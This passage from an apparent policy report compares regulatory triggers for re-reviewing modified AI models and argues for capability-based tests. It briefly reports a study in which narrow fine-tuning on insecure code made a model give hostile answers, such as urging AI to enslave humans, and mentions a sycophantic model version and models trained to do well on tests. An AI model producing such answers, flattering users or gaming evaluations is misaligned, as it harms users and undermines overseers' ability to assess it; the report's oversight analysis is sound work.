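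The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to what a host needs. A signatory must update its safety report on a model when it has reason to believe the report's case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training or access to new tools can provide such a reason. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the updated report and the risk assessment supporting it before release. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The online tool would probably require an update, and so would the retrained version if its abilities changed materially. The filter fix probably wouldn't, unless it weakened the safety case.

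California's SB 53 requires developers to report on new frontier models and on "substantially modified" versions of old ones. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

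| Rules | Who first decides that a change is material | Whether a foreign authority hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | The manufacturer, subject to the FAA | When a change needs validation abroad, but usually not for minor changes |
| FDA change-control plans | The manufacturer, by comparing the change with the plan | No routine notice |
| UN Regulation 156 | The carmaker, then the approving authority | Yes, when the authority grants, extends or refuses an approval |
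| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | No routine notice outside the EU |
| Code of Practice | The developer | The EU's AI Office receives the updated report |
| SB 53 | The developer, by its own published criteria | No notice, but anyone can read the report |

Under all of these rules, the company is the first to judge how big a change is. This is hard to avoid, because only the company knows a change is coming, but the company also has the most to gain from calling the change small. The EU, as a host for American models, has the best access to information about changes. Country C would receive no information directly and would have to rely on California's public reports.

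### Why small changes are hard to judge

Sorting changes by size works when engineers can predict what each change will affect. They can calculate how much a new seat design changes an aircraft's weight, and can usually show that it doesn't affect the engines. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) explains that traditional aviation standards assume deterministic behavior, which AI often lacks. Nobody can tell from a list of changed parameters in a language model which areas the change won't affect.

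Small changes to a model can have wide effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. An authority that reviewed this change as a programming update would have tested the model's code and probably missed the hostile answers.

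A compute threshold would miss it too. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the Commission's threshold is 10²⁶. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on two million tokens, enough for several thousand short examples, takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in total. That is roughly one 80-millionth of the threshold. The Commission's threshold may be sensible for deciding which company is responsible for a model, but it is a poor measure of danger.

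General-purpose models also have no bounded intended use, which is an even bigger problem. Fibresolve helps diagnose one disease, so a few hundred patients can be enough to test an update reasonably well. People use a general-purpose model for homework, medical questions, programming and much else, and no list of tests covers all these uses. If A's authority defined the intended use as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", almost any change would fall within it. If it wrote a list of approved uses, the developer couldn't enforce the list, and people would find new uses within days.

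### Measuring the model instead of the change

A's authority could avoid much of this difficulty by measuring what each new version does. The countries would agree on tests and limits, and the developer would run the tests on the finished system, including its filters and tools. A new version would need a full review if, for example, it was much better at hacking than the last fully reviewed version or refused fewer harmful requests, regardless of what the developer had changed or how much.

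Aviation has a rule somewhat like this. For most jets, US federal regulations (eCFR) class any voluntary change that may increase noise as an "acoustical change", even if it is otherwise minor. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy similarly required a full assessment of an AI model if it became notably more capable on automated tests in risky subjects, or after six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated.

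With triggers like these, the filter fix could go out after a few hours of automated tests. The retrained version would get a full review if its test results had changed too much. The online tool would need a separate rule, because tests of a model's answers can't show what it will do with an email account. Any major new ability to act in the world should therefore trigger a review automatically.

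More tests also mean more false alarms. If an authority runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Lowering each test's chance to 0.25% reduces the overall chance to about 5%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 97% to 95.5%, each test would then need about 4,800 harmful requests per version instead of 2,500. Testing 20 languages would produce 96,000 answers per version. People couldn't mark that many for every update, and the automated judges in the international network's exercises often disagreed with human markers.

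The triggers would also miss anything the tests didn't measure. A trigger based on OpenAI's existing tests would probably have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests, even without meaning to cheat. B's institute could help by keeping some of its own questions secret, running them on each new version, and telling A and C when a result crossed the limit. An occasional warning would be more useful to C's lawyers than 43 files a year.
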